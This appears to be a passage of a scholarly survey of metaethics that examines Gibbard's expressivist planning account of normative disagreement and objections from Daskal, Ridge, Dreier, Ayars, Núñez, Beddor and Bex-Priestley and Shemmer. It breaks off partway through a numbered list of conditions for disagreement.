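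A good reason to include beliefs is that a plan is useful only if the person in the situation can tell when it applies. Daskal gives "buy low, sell high" as a plan that fails this test, since investors don't know until later whether today's price is low. "Leave contaminated water alone" is equally useless to a man who has no reason to suspect the water in his glass. We may still feel that he makes a mistake if he drinks, and Daskal explains how Gibbard can allow for this. We can plan to drink if we have only the man's evidence, and plan not to drink in a similar situation where we know about the contamination. People ask both what someone should do given what he knows and what he should do given the facts, so Gibbard can use both the top row and the middle row.

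It is harder to decide whether a person's goals should count as part of their circumstances. Leaving goals out implies that the badminton players disagree when they don't. Including them seems to imply that Jeremy and Alice don't disagree about whether fasting matters, when in fact they do. One could include only some goals, so that your attitude to badminton counts as part of your circumstances but the thirsty man's devotion to the fast does not. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer doubt that there is a method for deciding which mental states to include. One could try including tastes and excluding values, but Jeremy may think of fasting as a taste and Alice may not. They would then be planning for different circumstances and so would not count as disagreeing, even though this is where they disagree most deeply.

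Bex-Priestley and Shemmer do not consider this objection conclusive, because they only doubt that a method exists and Gibbard might still supply one. They put more weight on a separate worry, that people with different plans seem merely to differ rather than disagree, even when they plan for the same circumstances.

Gibbard may not need a method, because including a goal in the circumstances doesn't oblige the planner to follow it. When he considers being someone who delights in torture, he plans to abhor torture even then. Similarly, a stricter opponent of fasting than Jeremy could plan to drink even if he himself cared about the fast, and the bottom row would then show a disagreement with Alice. Few people take such a view of badminton. If they imagine not caring about a game, they plan to play it however they like. On this approach, the circumstances can always include the full description,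 and people's plans will still differ when they disagree about which goals are worth following.

### Planning to be a murderer

Daskal's main argument is that a planner can't easily set the agent's goals aside. He imagines Mortis, a psychopathic murderer who would still prefer to murder after thinking everything through calmly and vividly, and who can't identify any adviser more trustworthy than his own idealised self. To plan for being Mortis, Daskal argues, I must take up Mortis's perspective. From that perspective, my actual views about murder are only a stranger's opinions, and Mortis has no reason to defer to them. Daskal concludes that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis. He still thinks it is wrong for Mortis to murder, but argues that Gibbard can't say so, because planning to murder in Mortis's place already amounts to endorsing what Mortis does.

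If condemning Mortis meant planning for being in his situation with one's own mind, you and I would not be agreeing when we both condemned him, because I would be planning for his situation with my mind and you for his situation with yours. Someone with a mind like Mortis's who approved of the murders would be planning for yet another situation, and so would disagree with neither of us. This is the problem of Jeremy and Alice again. Daskal thinks plans to feel guilt or resentment can't express the condemnation either. To plan how to feel if I were Mortis, or an admirer with a mind like his, I have to take up a perspective from which there is nothing to feel guilty about or to resent.

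Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, accepts for the sake of argument that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis, but replies that Gibbard can assess planners as well as plans. People who plan together need some view about whose judgment to trust. We can find Mortis's judgment so monstrous that we give it no weight, and call him mistaken for that reason, even if his plan makes sense given his mind. Kurth admits that we could say this only among ourselves, not to Mortis. Gibbard, he notes, accepts this limit and says that discussing how to live depends on people having "sufficiently congruent reactions". This reply lets us criticize Mortis, but it doesn't show that we disagree with him.

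Kurth gives what seems to be a better reply in a footnote. Answering "What would I plan to do if I were Mortis?" requires a prediction, and the answer may well be murder, whereas answering "What to do if I am Mortis?" requires a plan, and I can plan not to murder. Kurth is not sure that this works, because Gibbard says little about how to plan for being someone who cannot see what is wrong with his own preferences. But Gibbard treats the torturer this way. The plan also avoids the fault of "buy low, sell high", because Mortis can tell what refraining from murder would involve. He has no wish to refrain, but Gibbard never required that a plan for someone else's position appeal to the person in it.

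### Nobody can plan to be a country

Mortis is a person, but people also judge what states, companies and sports teams ought to do, and Ridge argues that Gibbard cannot account for these judgments. Take the judgment that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq in 2003. On Gibbard's account, this is a plan for being in exactly the circumstances the United States was in, which include being a very large country that can declare war. Ridge argues that no individual can have such a plan, although individuals obviously make the judgment. If he is right, two people who argue about the invasion have no plans that could conflict.

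Ridge bases this on functionalism, the view that a mental state is an intention or a belief because of the role it plays in a person's mental life. People who intend to do something generally believe that they intend it, and they would normally try to do it if they believed the occasion had come. Ridge does not rely on the judgment not feeling like a plan, because expressivists already say that normative judgments can differ from how they seem to the person making them.

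Judgments about individuals fit the planning account well enough. If I say that Frankenstein ought not to have created his monster, and you ask whether I mean that I wouldn't have in his shoes, I can say yes. But if you ask a supporter of the Iraq war whether she plans to invade Iraq in case she is the United States, she will say that she has no plans for being a country. It is no easier to say what she would try to do if she came to believe she was one. She would have to be badly deluded, and her present opinions about foreign policy are a poor guide to how she would then behave.

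Ridge thinks people can plan to be Superman or an intelligent dolphin, and he uses Gibbard's point about remote possibilities to explain how this differs from planning to be the United States. I can't be completely certain that my present life isn't a dream from which I will wake up as Superman, and I have some idea of what that would be like. There is nothing it is like to be the United States, so Ridge can make no sense of waking up as the United States. He also contrasts planning to be the United States with Gibbard's example of an alcoholic who plans not to drink on Saturday but will very probably give in. The alcoholic at least believes that he has this plan, and he can take precautions, such as keeping away from temptation.

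Ridge considers several replies. Expressivists could reject functionalism, but Gibbard and Blackburn both describe their own views as versions of it. Expressivists could also say that a judgment about a country is really about the people who run it. Ridge's counterexample is someone who thinks that the United States ought to pass a petrol tax but that his own senator, having promised to oppose new taxes, ought not to vote for it. An egoist could even think that the tax would serve the country's ends and that every politician ought to vote against it to stay popular. This view is strange but coherent, so the judgment about the country can't just be a judgment about the politicians.

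Ridge rejects the suggestion that people pretend to be the country and plan within the pretence. When he plays Star Wars with his son and plans, as Darth Vader, to destroy an inhabited planet, he does not judge that Vader ought to do it. And if two people would play Vader differently, they have different tastes in role-play rather than a disagreement.

Ridge admits that he has no conclusive argument that planning to be a country is impossible. Gibbard's formal model allows such plans, since a hyperplan could include an entry for being the United States in 2003. But this leaves Dreier's question about what state of mind the entry stands for. A more promising reply might begin with plans that people make together. An American who says "We ought not to invade" could be helping to plan for a group she belongs to, as Blackburn and his wife plan together for their house. This reply wouldn't cover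 a Norwegian who makes the same judgment about the United States.

Ridge's own solution divides the judgment into two parts. One is an intention to reject certain standards for deciding what to do and to act only as the remaining standards allow. The other is an ordinary belief about what those remaining standards require. Someone who thinks that the United States ought to pass a petrol tax believes that every standard she has not rejected would require it to do so. She can work this out without planning to be a country, just as she can work out what the rules of chess require of a computer. Reasons that only a group could have, such as a reason to carry out the general will of its members, remain a difficulty. It is unclear why an individual's intentions about her own conduct would include a standard that could never apply to her. Ridge suggests deriving such reasons from principles that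 also apply to individuals, such as a requirement to act with integrity, but he leaves the details to later work.

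## From 2009: the objection that plans for one's own conduct do not conflict

Even if Gibbard can say exactly what belongs to a person's circumstances, so that two people plan for the same case, their plans may not conflict, because each has only planned what to do herself. In Ayars's example, you and I are gossiping in a coffee shop. I judge that Mary should leave her marriage, and you judge that it is not the case that she should. On Gibbard's account, I plan to leave if I am Mary in her exact situation, while your plan for being Mary lets you stay. If each of us could wake up as Mary, I could leave and you could stay without either of us stopping the other, even though we obviously disagree about Mary.

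Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To judge that Mary should leave is to plan to leave if one is Mary in her situation.
2. A plan of this kind settles only its owner's conduct. Mine is about what I am to do if I am Mary, and yours is about what you are to do if you are Mary.
3. Two people do not disagree just because they have different plans for their own conduct, even if no one person could coherently have both plans.
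4. So you and I do not disagree about Mary.

Gibbard accepts claim 1, but he can challenge claim 2 by saying that both plans are for being the same woman in the same marriage, which gives them a common subject. He can also challenge claim 3 by saying that people who think together about how to live have reason to accept or reject each other's plans, as they do their own earlier ones. Most attempts to help him also reject claim 3 and look for something that turns a difference in plans into a disagreement. Dreier suggests it may be enough that one person could not coherently hold both attitudes. Ridge appeals to the advice people would give, and Bex-Priestley and Shemmer appeal to a common project that gives at least one of the parties reason to change their mind. Ayars accepts claims 2 and 3 but rejects claim 1, because she thinks judging what Mary should do is deciding on Mary's behalf. One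 could also accept the conclusion and say that you and I only seem to disagree, but this sort of conclusion made speaker relativism so hard to believe.

### Contradictory contents without disagreement

Gibbard's formal model can make claim 3 look false, because it seems to show that we disagree about Mary in the same way as people with contradictory beliefs. The model represents my judgment by the set of hyperplans that require leaving if one is Mary, and yours by the set of all other hyperplans. These sets have no member in common, and neither do the sets of possible worlds that represent contradictory beliefs about the weather.

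Dreier argued in 2009 that this does not follow. One of his examples comes from Andy Egan, a philosopher who works on centred content. Egan is in Canberra and thinks that Sydney is nearby, while you are in Boston and think that it is not. Philosophers often model such thoughts with centred worlds, each of which is a possible world *w* together with a person *i* in it. The content of Egan's thought is then

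N = {⟨w, i⟩ : Sydney is near i in w}

and the content of yours is the set of all the other centred worlds. Egan accepts N and you reject it, but you don't disagree. Once you both know that Egan is near Sydney and you are not, there is nothing left to argue about. MacFarlane had made the same point about time. If you say at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and I deny it at three, we may be accepting and rejecting the same tensed content, but we are talking about different moments.

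Dreier also argues more generally that expressivism shares its formal objects with indexical relativism, a theory that leaves no room for disagreement. Gibbard represents "Anthony ought to give battle" by a set of pairs, each made up of a world and a hyperplan. One can rewrite this set as a function that takes each hyperplan to the worlds where Anthony is in a situation for which that hyperplan requires giving battle. An indexical relativist represents a moral sentence by a function that takes each speaker's moral outlook to the worlds where the sentence is true as that speaker uses it. Moral outlooks and hyperplans are so alike formally that the two functions are practically the same object. But indexical relativism implied that Dreier and the utilitarian Alastair were talking past each other about Iraq. If expressivists can do better, it must be because of what they say about the states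 of mind that the formal objects represent.

Perhaps whether people disagree depends on how they use a sentence in conversation. MacFarlane suggested that a hearer may challenge an assertion if she has good grounds for thinking it inaccurate from her own standpoint, and that the speaker meets the challenge by showing that it is accurate from his. Dreier shows that people can follow these rules without disagreeing. He invents the sentence "It is throbby in here", which people may assert when they have a headache. Dreier has a headache and asserts it. His companion feels fine, so she finds the assertion inaccurate from her standpoint and challenges it. He holds his head and reaches for the ibuprofen, which shows that the assertion is accurate from his. Both have followed the rules, but they don't disagree, since they differ only in whether they have a headache.

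The problem with the headache game is that there is nothing to persuade anyone of, not that it is pointless. Many people think it pointless to argue about whether human beings have three dimensions or four, or about what would have happened if Al Gore had become president, but we can still recognise these as disagreements, even if neither side could ever persuade the other. MacFarlane also suggested that challenges create an uncomfortable feeling of controversy, and that people bring their attitudes into line to get rid of it. Dreier thinks this is backwards, since I will feel challenged by your state of mind only if I already take it to disagree with mine. He concludes that expressivists need an independent account of what it is for two states of mind to disagree.

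### The last dose of painkiller

One candidate is practical clash, where one person's carrying out a plan prevents another from carrying out theirs. Paul Horwich, a philosopher of language whom Dreier quotes, suspected that even factual disagreement might consist in this. If you and I disagree about whether an act will bring about something we both want, one of us will favour the act and the other won't, and we might even fight over it. Normative judgments lead to decisions more directly than factual beliefs do, so on this view there is at least as much reason to count differences in them as disagreements. The same reasoning doesn't apply to differences in headaches, because people don't need to coordinate their headaches.

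Dreier tests this on two cases. In the first, you think we ought to save the whales and I think our resources ought to go elsewhere. The more you succeed, the less I do, so we clash as well as disagree. In the second, we both have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. You think people ought to put up with pain rather than take drugs, and I think they ought to relieve it with tested drugs. We disagree, but I am delighted for you to act on your view, because it leaves the dose for me. We would clash if you came to agree with me and tried to get to the bottle first.

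| Your view | My view | Do we disagree? | Do we clash? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the whales | Spend the money elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Put up with the pain | Take the painkiller | Yes | No |
| Take the painkiller | Take the painkiller | No | Yes |

The test fails for norms that give each person an aim of her own, such as getting rid of her own headache. Dreier notes that the test goes wrong in the same cases if we change it to whether we have an interest in coordinating our attitudes. Gibbard's own definition sorts these cases correctly. When you plan for being me, with my headache, you plan to leave the dose alone, and I plan to take it, so we disagree. If we both think people ought to take painkillers, our plans agree for both positions, as the badminton players' did. But Gibbard still lacks a reason for thinking that the difference between our plans in the second row is a disagreement.

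Dreier's tentative proposal starts from preferences, which, unlike desires, have to be coherent. Desires can conflict without anything being wrong. Someone may want to speak to a large and critical audience and also be terrified of doing it, and she can balance the two without giving up either. But suppose you prefer taking the last Thai dumpling to leaving it for someone else, and you also prefer being polite to being rude. When you realise that being polite means leaving the dumpling, you have to change one of your preferences, much as you would have to change your beliefs if you noticed that they were inconsistent. Dreier has no full explanation of why preferences have to be coherent, but he suspects it is because preferring is closely related to choosing.

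If normative statements express preferences, or something similar, this demand for coherence might apply to them too. Two people would disagree when one of them could not add the other's attitude to her own without changing her mind about something. Dreier's suggestion that Judith is indifferent about invitations is part of this proposal. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) also uses preferences, modeling disagreement about taste as a new kind of incompatibility between them.

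But the proposal seems to classify too many cases as disagreements. If I prefer soup for my lunch and you prefer salad for yours, I couldn't coherently add your preference to mine, yet we have nothing to disagree about. Beddor raises this problem in *Relativism and Expressivism* with an example in which Aliya wants to get the last slice of a cake and Bruno wants not to get it. Both desires can be satisfied, like Meg's and Peg's desires for different parts of a cupcake. Requiring that the two attitudes can't both be satisfied would avoid the problem, but then the painkiller case would no longer count as a disagreement.

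Gibbard's contingency plans can avoid the problem in the cake case. If Aliya plans for being Bruno, with his lack of appetite, she will probably plan to leave the cake, so their complete plans agree. In the painkiller case, by contrast, you plan to put up with the pain even if you are me. Dreier's test is therefore much more accurate when applied to complete contingency plans than to ordinary preferences, but this doesn't explain why incoherence within one mind should matter between two minds.

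An expressivist might instead follow Gibbard and take disagreement as basic. Dreier allows this, since explanations have to stop somewhere, as long as nobody seriously doubts that the attitudes one starts from do disagree. But that condition brings back his worry that the ordinary notion of disagreement may apply only to states of mind that represent facts. The soup and salad example strengthens the worry by showing that different people's preferences do not clearly conflict.

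### What my plan forbids you

Dreier asks expressivists to explain why two people's plans disagree. Ayars argues that they don't disagree. My plan requires me to leave if I am Mary. Your plan permits you not to leave if you are Mary, but it applies only to your conduct. So my plan doesn't forbid anything that yours permits. Ayars compares our two judgments, as Gibbard understands them, to my thinking "I'm happy" while you think "I'm not". One person could not coherently think both, but there is no conflict between us.

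She also compares them to plans for a day off. If I plan to go to the beach and you plan either to go or to stay at home, our plans differ, but we don't disagree. This comparison is less convincing, because you and I have each planned only our own day, whereas in the gossip about Mary we have both planned for being Mary. Gibbard would say we disagree about the beach if you also have a plan for being me today that permits staying at home, while mine requires going.

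Ayars accepts that Gibbard has solved the negation problem by showing why one person can't coherently make both judgments about Mary. But the same kind of proof works for happiness. No centred world has a centre who is both happy and not happy, so anyone who thinks "I'm happy" and "I'm not happy" has ruled out every centred world. This shows that such a person is confused, but not that a happy person disagrees with an unhappy one. Gibbard's solution concerns two judgments held by one person, while the objection concerns judgments held by different people.

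Ayars adds that her problem would remain even if someone gave the independent account of disagreement that Dreier wants. She would be right if the account only explained how two states of mind conflict within one person, but an account of how one person's state of mind can conflict with another's would answer her objection.

Ayars has two more objections to Gibbard, both about what people are disagreeing about. The first is that his account gives these judgments the wrong subject. Gossip about Mary is about Mary, but a plan for what to do if I am Mary is partly about me. The belief that I would be nervous if I were Zoe is likewise partly about me, unlike the belief that Zoe is nervous. Gibbard points out that people often advise others by saying "If I were you, I wouldn't do that". Ayars replies that imagining oneself in someone's place may just be a good way to work out what she should do.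 I might work out whether Zoe is nervous by asking whether I would be nervous in her position, but my conclusion would still be about Zoe. This seems a fair reply to the point about advice. The objection as a whole is weaker, because it relies on what the judgment seems to be about, and expressivists have always said that normative judgments can differ from how they seem.

The other objection is that Gibbard fails to distinguish two judgments when a person can accept one without the other. Ayars imagines an egomaniac who thinks that in every possible situation everyone should do what is best for *him*. The egomaniac accepts that if he is Mary, he should do what is best for Mary, since Mary's interests are then his own. He does not accept that Mary should do what is best for herself, because he knows he isn't Mary. Gibbard seems to have only one plan to assign to both judgments, a plan for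 what to do if one is Mary.

If Ayars is right, the egomaniac is also a counterexample to Gibbard's account of disagreement. Suppose you think that Mary should look after her own interests. You and the egomaniac each plan to serve Mary's interests in the case of being Mary, so you have the same plan for the same circumstances. But you disagree about what Mary should do, because he thinks she should serve him. Gibbard could answer that the egomaniac has two conflicting plans for being Mary, one to serve Mary and one to serve the egomaniac, and has failed to notice that they are for the same case. Ayars concedes that her example is not decisive. Some philosophers hold that believing Hesperus is rising and believing Phosphorus is rising are the same belief, because both are names for Venus, even though people can seem to have one belief without the other.

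### Enemies at the chessboard

Gibbard could avoid this by saying my judgment about Mary is an attitude to what *Mary* does. Núñez argues in *A dilemma for expressivism about normative judgements* that Gibbard would then face a different problem. Ana and Ben are playing chess, and it is Ana's move. Both think a player ought to make the move that gives her the best chance of winning. Ben thinks Ana will win if and only if she castles, while Ana thinks she will win if and only if she takes his knight. So Ben judges that Ana ought to castle, and Ana judges that she ought not to. They also despise each other, and Ben very much wants her not to castle.

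As in the poker case, Ben's judgment can't be a desire, intention or preference that Ana castle. An expressivist can instead say that Ben wants *himself* to castle if he is ever in Ana's position, while Ana wants herself not to castle in her current position. This accounts for Ben's hostility, but each attitude is about its holder's own conduct, so it is hard to see how Ben and Ana disagree. The two attitudes have to be about the same thing to explain the disagreement, but about different things to allow people to judge what their enemies ought to do.

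The example is not ideal for showing the loss of disagreement, because Ana and Ben hold different beliefs about which move will win. They would disagree about the winning move even if they had no views about what anyone ought to do. Núñez fixes this by adding a spectator in *Expressivism, Moral Psychology and Direction of Fit*, a fuller version of the argument for the *Oxford Handbook of Metaethics*. Jack is playing Sally and judges that she ought to castle, though he hopes she won't. Judy is watching and agrees that castling is Sally's best move, but she judges that Sally ought not to castle because she thinks people ought to let others win at games. Jack and Judy's disagreement about what Sally ought to do therefore can't be explained by different beliefs about chess.

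In this version, Núñez also specifies more exactly which attitudes the dilemma is about, using an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper has a list of things to buy, and a detective secretly keeps a list of what he buys. If an item on the shopper's list is missing from his cart, he puts it in the cart. If the detective notices a mismatch, she corrects her list. Desires and intentions work like the shopper's list, since they move people to make the world match them, and beliefs work like the detective's. The dilemma applies to any expressivist who says normative judgments work like the shopper's list.

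Gibbard replies that Jack and Judy are planning for being the very same person in the very same situation, which gives them the "stability of subject matter" that disagreement requires. Núñez answers with a pair of beliefs. Suppose Jack believes that he would castle if he were Sally, and Judy believes that she would not. They are both thinking about being Sally in the same position, but they don't disagree, because each belief is about the person who holds it. This remains true if a theorist leaves the believers out of the content and says that Jack ascribes to himself the property of castling if he is Sally, while Judy ascribes to herself the property of not doing so, since each is still describing only himself or herself. Núñez thinks they also don't disagree if they prescribe these properties to themselves instead of ascribing them.

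This is a better comparison than happiness or a day at the beach, because the beliefs have the same "if I am Sally" structure as Gibbard's plans. It also answers a defence that the formal model suggests, which is that nothing in the *content* of Jack's plan refers to Jack, since hyperplans belong to nobody. Núñez can agree but reply that the plan is still Jack's, and that if it leads to anything, it leads to Jack's castling.

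Other conative attitudes face similar problems. The British philosopher R. M. Hare treated normative claims as universal prescriptions, so one could take Jack's judgment to be a preference that *everyone* in Sally's position castle. That gives Jack and Judy a common subject, but everyone includes Sally, and Jack does not want her to castle. In Mark Schroeder's version of expressivism, judging that Sally ought to castle is being in favour of blaming for not castling. Núñez asks who is to do the blaming. If Jack and Judy each favour only doing it themselves, their attitudes again concern different people's conduct. If they favour everyone's doing it, Jack has to want Sally to blame people for not castling, and he may not want that.

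Expressivists might instead deny that normative judgments move people to make the world match them. They might appeal, for example, to Gibbard's earlier notion of accepting a norm, which Núñez takes to include feeling something like anger or disgust when people break the norm. He thinks this leaves the disagreement unexplained. Jack could accept a norm that requires everyone to play to win, and still want nobody but himself to win. So accepting the norm can't include wanting other people to follow it, which means Jack and Judy don't disagree about what anyone is to do in the way that two diners disagree about where they are to eat. Feelings don't explain the disagreement either. Someone can coherently be repelled by both the thought of going out and the thought of staying in, but can't coherently judge both that they ought to go out and that they ought not to.

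Núñez grants that an expressivist may simply insist that normative disagreement consists in accepting conflicting norms. This might be true, but it would not explain anything. His complaint is close to Dreier's worry about taking disagreement as basic, but Núñez, unlike Dreier, has a view about what an explanation should look like. He suggests that two people disagree when they give conflicting answers to the same question. Beliefs answer questions about what is the case, and intentions answer questions about what some person or group is to do.

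An obvious suggestion is that Jack and Judy are answering the question of what to do if one is Sally. Núñez considers something like this in a footnote, and replies that "What to do?" is incomplete until we know *who* is to do it. A mother can decide where her child is to go to school, and a city planner can decide what one is to do in an emergency. But a decision must be for someone, because otherwise it would not lead anyone to think or act in a particular way. This is probably the main disagreement between Núñez and Gibbard. Gibbard thinks that when Holmes considers what to do in Mrs Hudson's plight, he takes up a question that she could be asking too, whereas Núñez thinks that Holmes can only be asking about his own conduct, however completely he imagines being her.

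### In defence of conflict between centred attitudes

The literature on centred content helps Gibbard less than one might expect. Ayars cites Egan, Richard, Ross and Schroeder, and Beddor for the claim that a conflict between centred contents is not enough for disagreement. She names only Ridge and Beddor as having accounts of disagreement that might help him. Beddor's *Subjective Disagreement* sets out the options most clearly. His main examples concern taste, though he also discusses morality. Ava finds the escargot tasty and Bert finds it disgusting, and they seem to disagree. But if her belief is that she enjoys the taste, and his is that he doesn't, they should disagree no more than Kim, who is hungry, disagrees with Sara, who has just eaten.

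Egan's defence is about assertion. When Ava says "This is tasty", she invites her hearers to take themselves to enjoy the taste, and when Bert denies it, he invites them to take themselves not to. No hearer can accept both invitations. One could treat the gossip about Mary the same way, as each of us inviting the other to adopt a plan for being Mary. This explains the conflict in a conversation, but Ava and Bert might eat their escargot in silence. Beddor thinks they would still disagree about whether it is tasty, just as two people can disagree about abortion without ever discussing it. It isn't enough to say that they would contradict each other if they talked, because a contrarian would contradict someone who shared all his opinions, and a sycophant would claim to agree with someone whose opinions he rejected.

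Marques and García-Carpintero, whom Beddor discusses, suggest that the attitudes are often about *us*. Perhaps Ava also wants the two of them to share a taste for snails, and Bert wants them to share a distaste, so their desires can't both be satisfied. This explains the disagreement between Blackburn and his wife, who have one house to run. But Ava may not care whether Bert shares her taste, and they will still differ over whether the escargot is tasty. Beddor counts this as a disagreement, though not a serious one. Mary's case is a clearer counterexample, because you and I disagree about her marriage even if I have no wish for you to share my view.

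Baker and Woods observe that liking something and disliking it seem to conflict directly, rather than through a conflict between propositions. Beddor replies that this conflict also needs explaining. Núñez doubts that there is always a conflict, since people enjoy horror films that frighten them, and can be both happy and sad that a friend got the job they wanted for themselves.

Beddor's own solution concerns the sentences people use to report disagreement. He proposes that "A disagrees with B over whether *p*" is true when "A believes that *p*" and "B believes that not *p*" are both true, or vice versa. For Kim and Sara, the report would be "Kim disagrees with Sara over whether she is hungry". Whichever of them "she" refers to, the other's belief is about herself, so we can't infer the report from it. The report about Ava and Bert needs no pronoun, so we can say that they disagree over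 whether the escargot is tasty. But Bert doesn't disagree with Ava over whether the escargot is tasty *to her*, even though on the standard theory of centred content Ava's belief is the same in both cases.

Gibbard could use Beddor's account to answer Ayars. "Mary should leave her marriage" contains no pronoun that refers to the person making the judgment. So if you accept the sentence and I reject it, we disagree over whether Mary should leave, even if the states of mind we express are plans for our own conduct. On Beddor's account, Ayars's comparison with "I'm happy" fails because "I" refers to a different person when each of us says it, while "Mary" refers to the same person.

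But this probably isn't enough for an expressivist. Gibbard wants to explain what normative sentences mean by starting from states of mind and the disagreements between them, whereas Beddor's account starts from the sentences. Beddor's account also has trouble with "It is throbby in here", which Dreier designed to express a headache without using a pronoun. If English had this sentence, we could truly report that Dreier believes it is throbby and that his companion believes it isn't. By Beddor's rule, they would then disagree over whether it is throbby. Beddor could say that the sentence contains a hidden pronoun, as "Sydney is nearby" perhaps does. He would then need a reason to think that "Mary should leave" doesn't contain one too, which is hard to give without saying something about how plans differ from headaches.

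They do differ in ways that matter here. Whether I am right to think that I'm happy depends on how I feel, and your thought about yourself depends on how you feel, so nothing that supports your thought counts against mine. But when you and I each plan for being Mary, we both consider how her husband treats her and what she would lose by leaving. If you notice something about the marriage that I had missed, I may have to change my plan. Núñez's pair of beliefs is closer to a pair of plans, because the position on the board bears on both what Jack would do if he were Sally and what Judy would do. But those beliefs also depend on Jack's and Judy's characters, so once they know enough about each other, each can accept both beliefs without giving anything up.

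It is less clear that I can do this with your plan. I can accept that you have it, as Jack can accept that Judy would not castle. If I also regard your plan for being Mary as no worse than mine, we merely differ, like two people who would step off with different feet. We disagree if I reject your plan as a wrong answer about Mary. So the comparison with self-descriptions fails for planners who reject each other's plans, but an expressivist still has to explain what rejecting a plan is. The expressivist could call it a further plan, about what to plan if I were you. But that would again be a plan for my own conduct, and Ayars could repeat her objection.

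## 2003 to 2021: what turns a difference in plans into a disagreement

If rejecting someone's plan is only one more plan for my own conduct, something else has to turn our difference into a disagreement. Gibbard proposes the benefit of thinking together, since people plan better if they treat one another's conclusions as right or wrong answers. But he recognizes that some people have nothing to gain from this.

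### Amy takes the low road

Late in *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard himself raises the objection that people with different plans may only have different personal characteristics, "like having different hair colors". Bex-Priestley and Shemmer use two travellers to show which cases his answer covers. Suppose you plan to take the high road and see a friend, whose judgment you admire, confidently taking the low road. You would wonder what she knows that you don't. Then you look again and see that the traveller is actually Amy, an amoralist who always makes abhorrent decisions. You stop wondering, and Amy won't reconsider either, because she thinks just as little of your decisions.

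Gibbard calls a situation like this an impasse. He concedes that if people had no way left to work towards agreement, they could find "no point" in treating questions of how to live as topics for disagreement. He hopes impasses will be rare.

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer think the concession gives up far too much. Linda is pro-life and plans never to have an abortion. Isha is pro-choice and doesn't rule it out. Each can do as she plans without getting in the other's way. To fit Gibbard's definition, we should add that Linda also plans not to have an abortion if she is Isha. Suppose each thinks the other's judgment on the subject is worthless. On Gibbard's account, nothing then makes their difference a disagreement. Yet most people would say that Linda and Isha disagree, and that the disagreement gets deeper as they become more entrenched.

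If my neighbour and I have the same goals, I can learn from her plans, but mostly because she knows facts about how to reach those goals. Our disagreement is then about the facts. If our basic goals differ, it is less clear what I could learn from her, even if we respect each other. Gibbard could say that she can also show me that a goal isn't worth having, but I would probably listen only if I already trusted her sense of what is worth wanting.

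Ridge adds that the benefits of thinking together don't require real disagreement. Planners could merely pretend to disagree, according to the summary in *Chapter 6* (2014), an online symposium on the disagreement chapter of his book *Impassioned Belief*. Someone who treated her friend's plan as if it contradicted her own would take it as seriously, and learn as much, as if it really did.

There are still some reasons to accept the concession. One contributor to the symposium imagines two people on planets so far apart that they could never interact. One thinks exercise is obligatory and the other thinks it is forbidden. The contributor isn't sure they disagree, and suspects that any feeling that they do comes from imagining them meeting. But he says his intuition also wavers slightly about someone in China with a different belief about the shape of the earth. Those beliefs clearly conflict,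 so the wavering is probably an effect of distance and not evidence about plans.

A better defence is that the abortion example is persuasive partly because of politics. Linda and Isha may vote on the same laws, in which case they have something to settle together even if neither listens to the other. If they lived in different centuries and wanted nothing from each other, the intuition that they disagree would be weaker, though I doubt it would disappear.

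Gibbard may also have conceded less than his critics think. Another contributor to the symposium reads him as holding that incompatible plans for the same circumstances already amount to disagreement. The argument about thinking together would then explain only why such disagreements matter and lead to disputes. In a 2011 paper that the contributor quotes, Gibbard discusses Wilberforce, a perfectly coherent man who denies that there were ever dinosaurs. No argument would change his mind, so there is no point in thinking together with him. Gibbard says we still disagree with him, because this is "part of the whole package" of regarding people as able to disagree. He says the same about fundamental disagreements over what to do.

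Ridge replied in the symposium that the comparison with Wilberforce doesn't help. Wilberforce's belief logically contradicts ours, so we can show that we disagree with him without arguing that a practice is useful. A contingency plan has the form "If *I* am in these circumstances, do this", and it isn't obvious that yours contradicts mine. Gibbard's later view does imply the intuitive verdict on Amy, but the only support for that verdict is that treating her plans as open to disagreement is part of a useful habit. A habit that is useful in general can still lead us to the wrong verdict on Amy.

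### What Ant and Bill would advise

Ridge still connects disagreement with conversation, but he does not require an actual conversation to have any point. In a 2013 paper he proposed that two people disagree about what a third should do if they would give her conflicting advice if they were honest, fully candid and not hypocritical. Their advice conflicts if she could not do everything they advise without being irrational.

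Bex-Priestley and Shemmer illustrate this with Ant, a Kantian, and Bill, a follower of John Stuart Mill. Ant thinks it would be wrong for Sue to carry out a particular killing and would advise her not to do it. Bill thinks it would be right and would advise her to go ahead. The account doesn't require that Ant and Bill have met or would listen to each other, so it can handle impasses. It also handles the poker case, because if I were honest I would tell my opponent to fold, however much I hoped he would raise.

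The clause about irrationality extends the account to beliefs. Someone could follow one person's advice to believe that the earth is round and another's to believe that it is flat, but she would be irrational to believe both. Ridge thinks the account also explains why people don't disagree in supposition or fantasy, since someone who expresses a fantasy isn't advising anyone to share it. The contributor who opened the symposium doubts this, because a parent who tells a bedtime story invites the children to share a fantasy.

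A more serious problem is that people's advice can differ from their judgments. Bill may think the killing would be right but that advising it would do harm, perhaps because everyone would then see him as a monster. Ant may think Sue should reach the decision by herself, and so tell her only to think harder. The same can happen with beliefs. One symposium contributor imagines a dinosaur-denier who has built so much of his self-conception on the denial that we could not in good faith advise him to give it up, even though we would still disagree with him.

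Ridge could ask instead what Ant would tell Sue if he had to give specific advice, she had to follow it, and nobody would ever find out. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer say this amounts to asking what Ant would make Sue do if she were his puppet, which sounds much like asking what he would do if he were Sue. In that case, Ridge's account is hardly different from Gibbard's.

I don't think the two questions are quite the same, because if my poker opponent were my puppet, I would make him raise. But this difference doesn't help Ridge, because the puppet question gives the wrong result in the poker case. He needs the question of what to do in the opponent's place, which is Gibbard's question.

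Judgments about what someone *may* do are also difficult for Ridge. If you think that Mary must leave her marriage and I think only that she may stay, you would advise her to leave, but I have no conflicting advice. In his book, Ridge suggests that I would advise her to treat staying as a live option. A symposium contributor answers that I might also think she needn't consider staying. Ridge then suggests that, if asked, I would have to tell her to do as she likes, and that nobody can coherently plan both to leave and to do as they like. He admits that Mary could follow both pieces of advice by making sure she never feels inclined to stay.

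The same contributor raises another objection, which he thinks may not be very serious but which seems to me the hardest to answer. Ant and Bill would give Sue conflicting advice *because* they disagree. If so, the advice is a sign of their disagreement and can't be what the disagreement consists in.

### Painting the same fence

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer think that Gibbard and Ridge both rely on a project that people may not share. For Gibbard the project is learning from each other how to live, and for Ridge it is advising the same person. Their own theory makes the shared project an explicit condition. Two people disagree if and only if:

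1. They have different attitudes.
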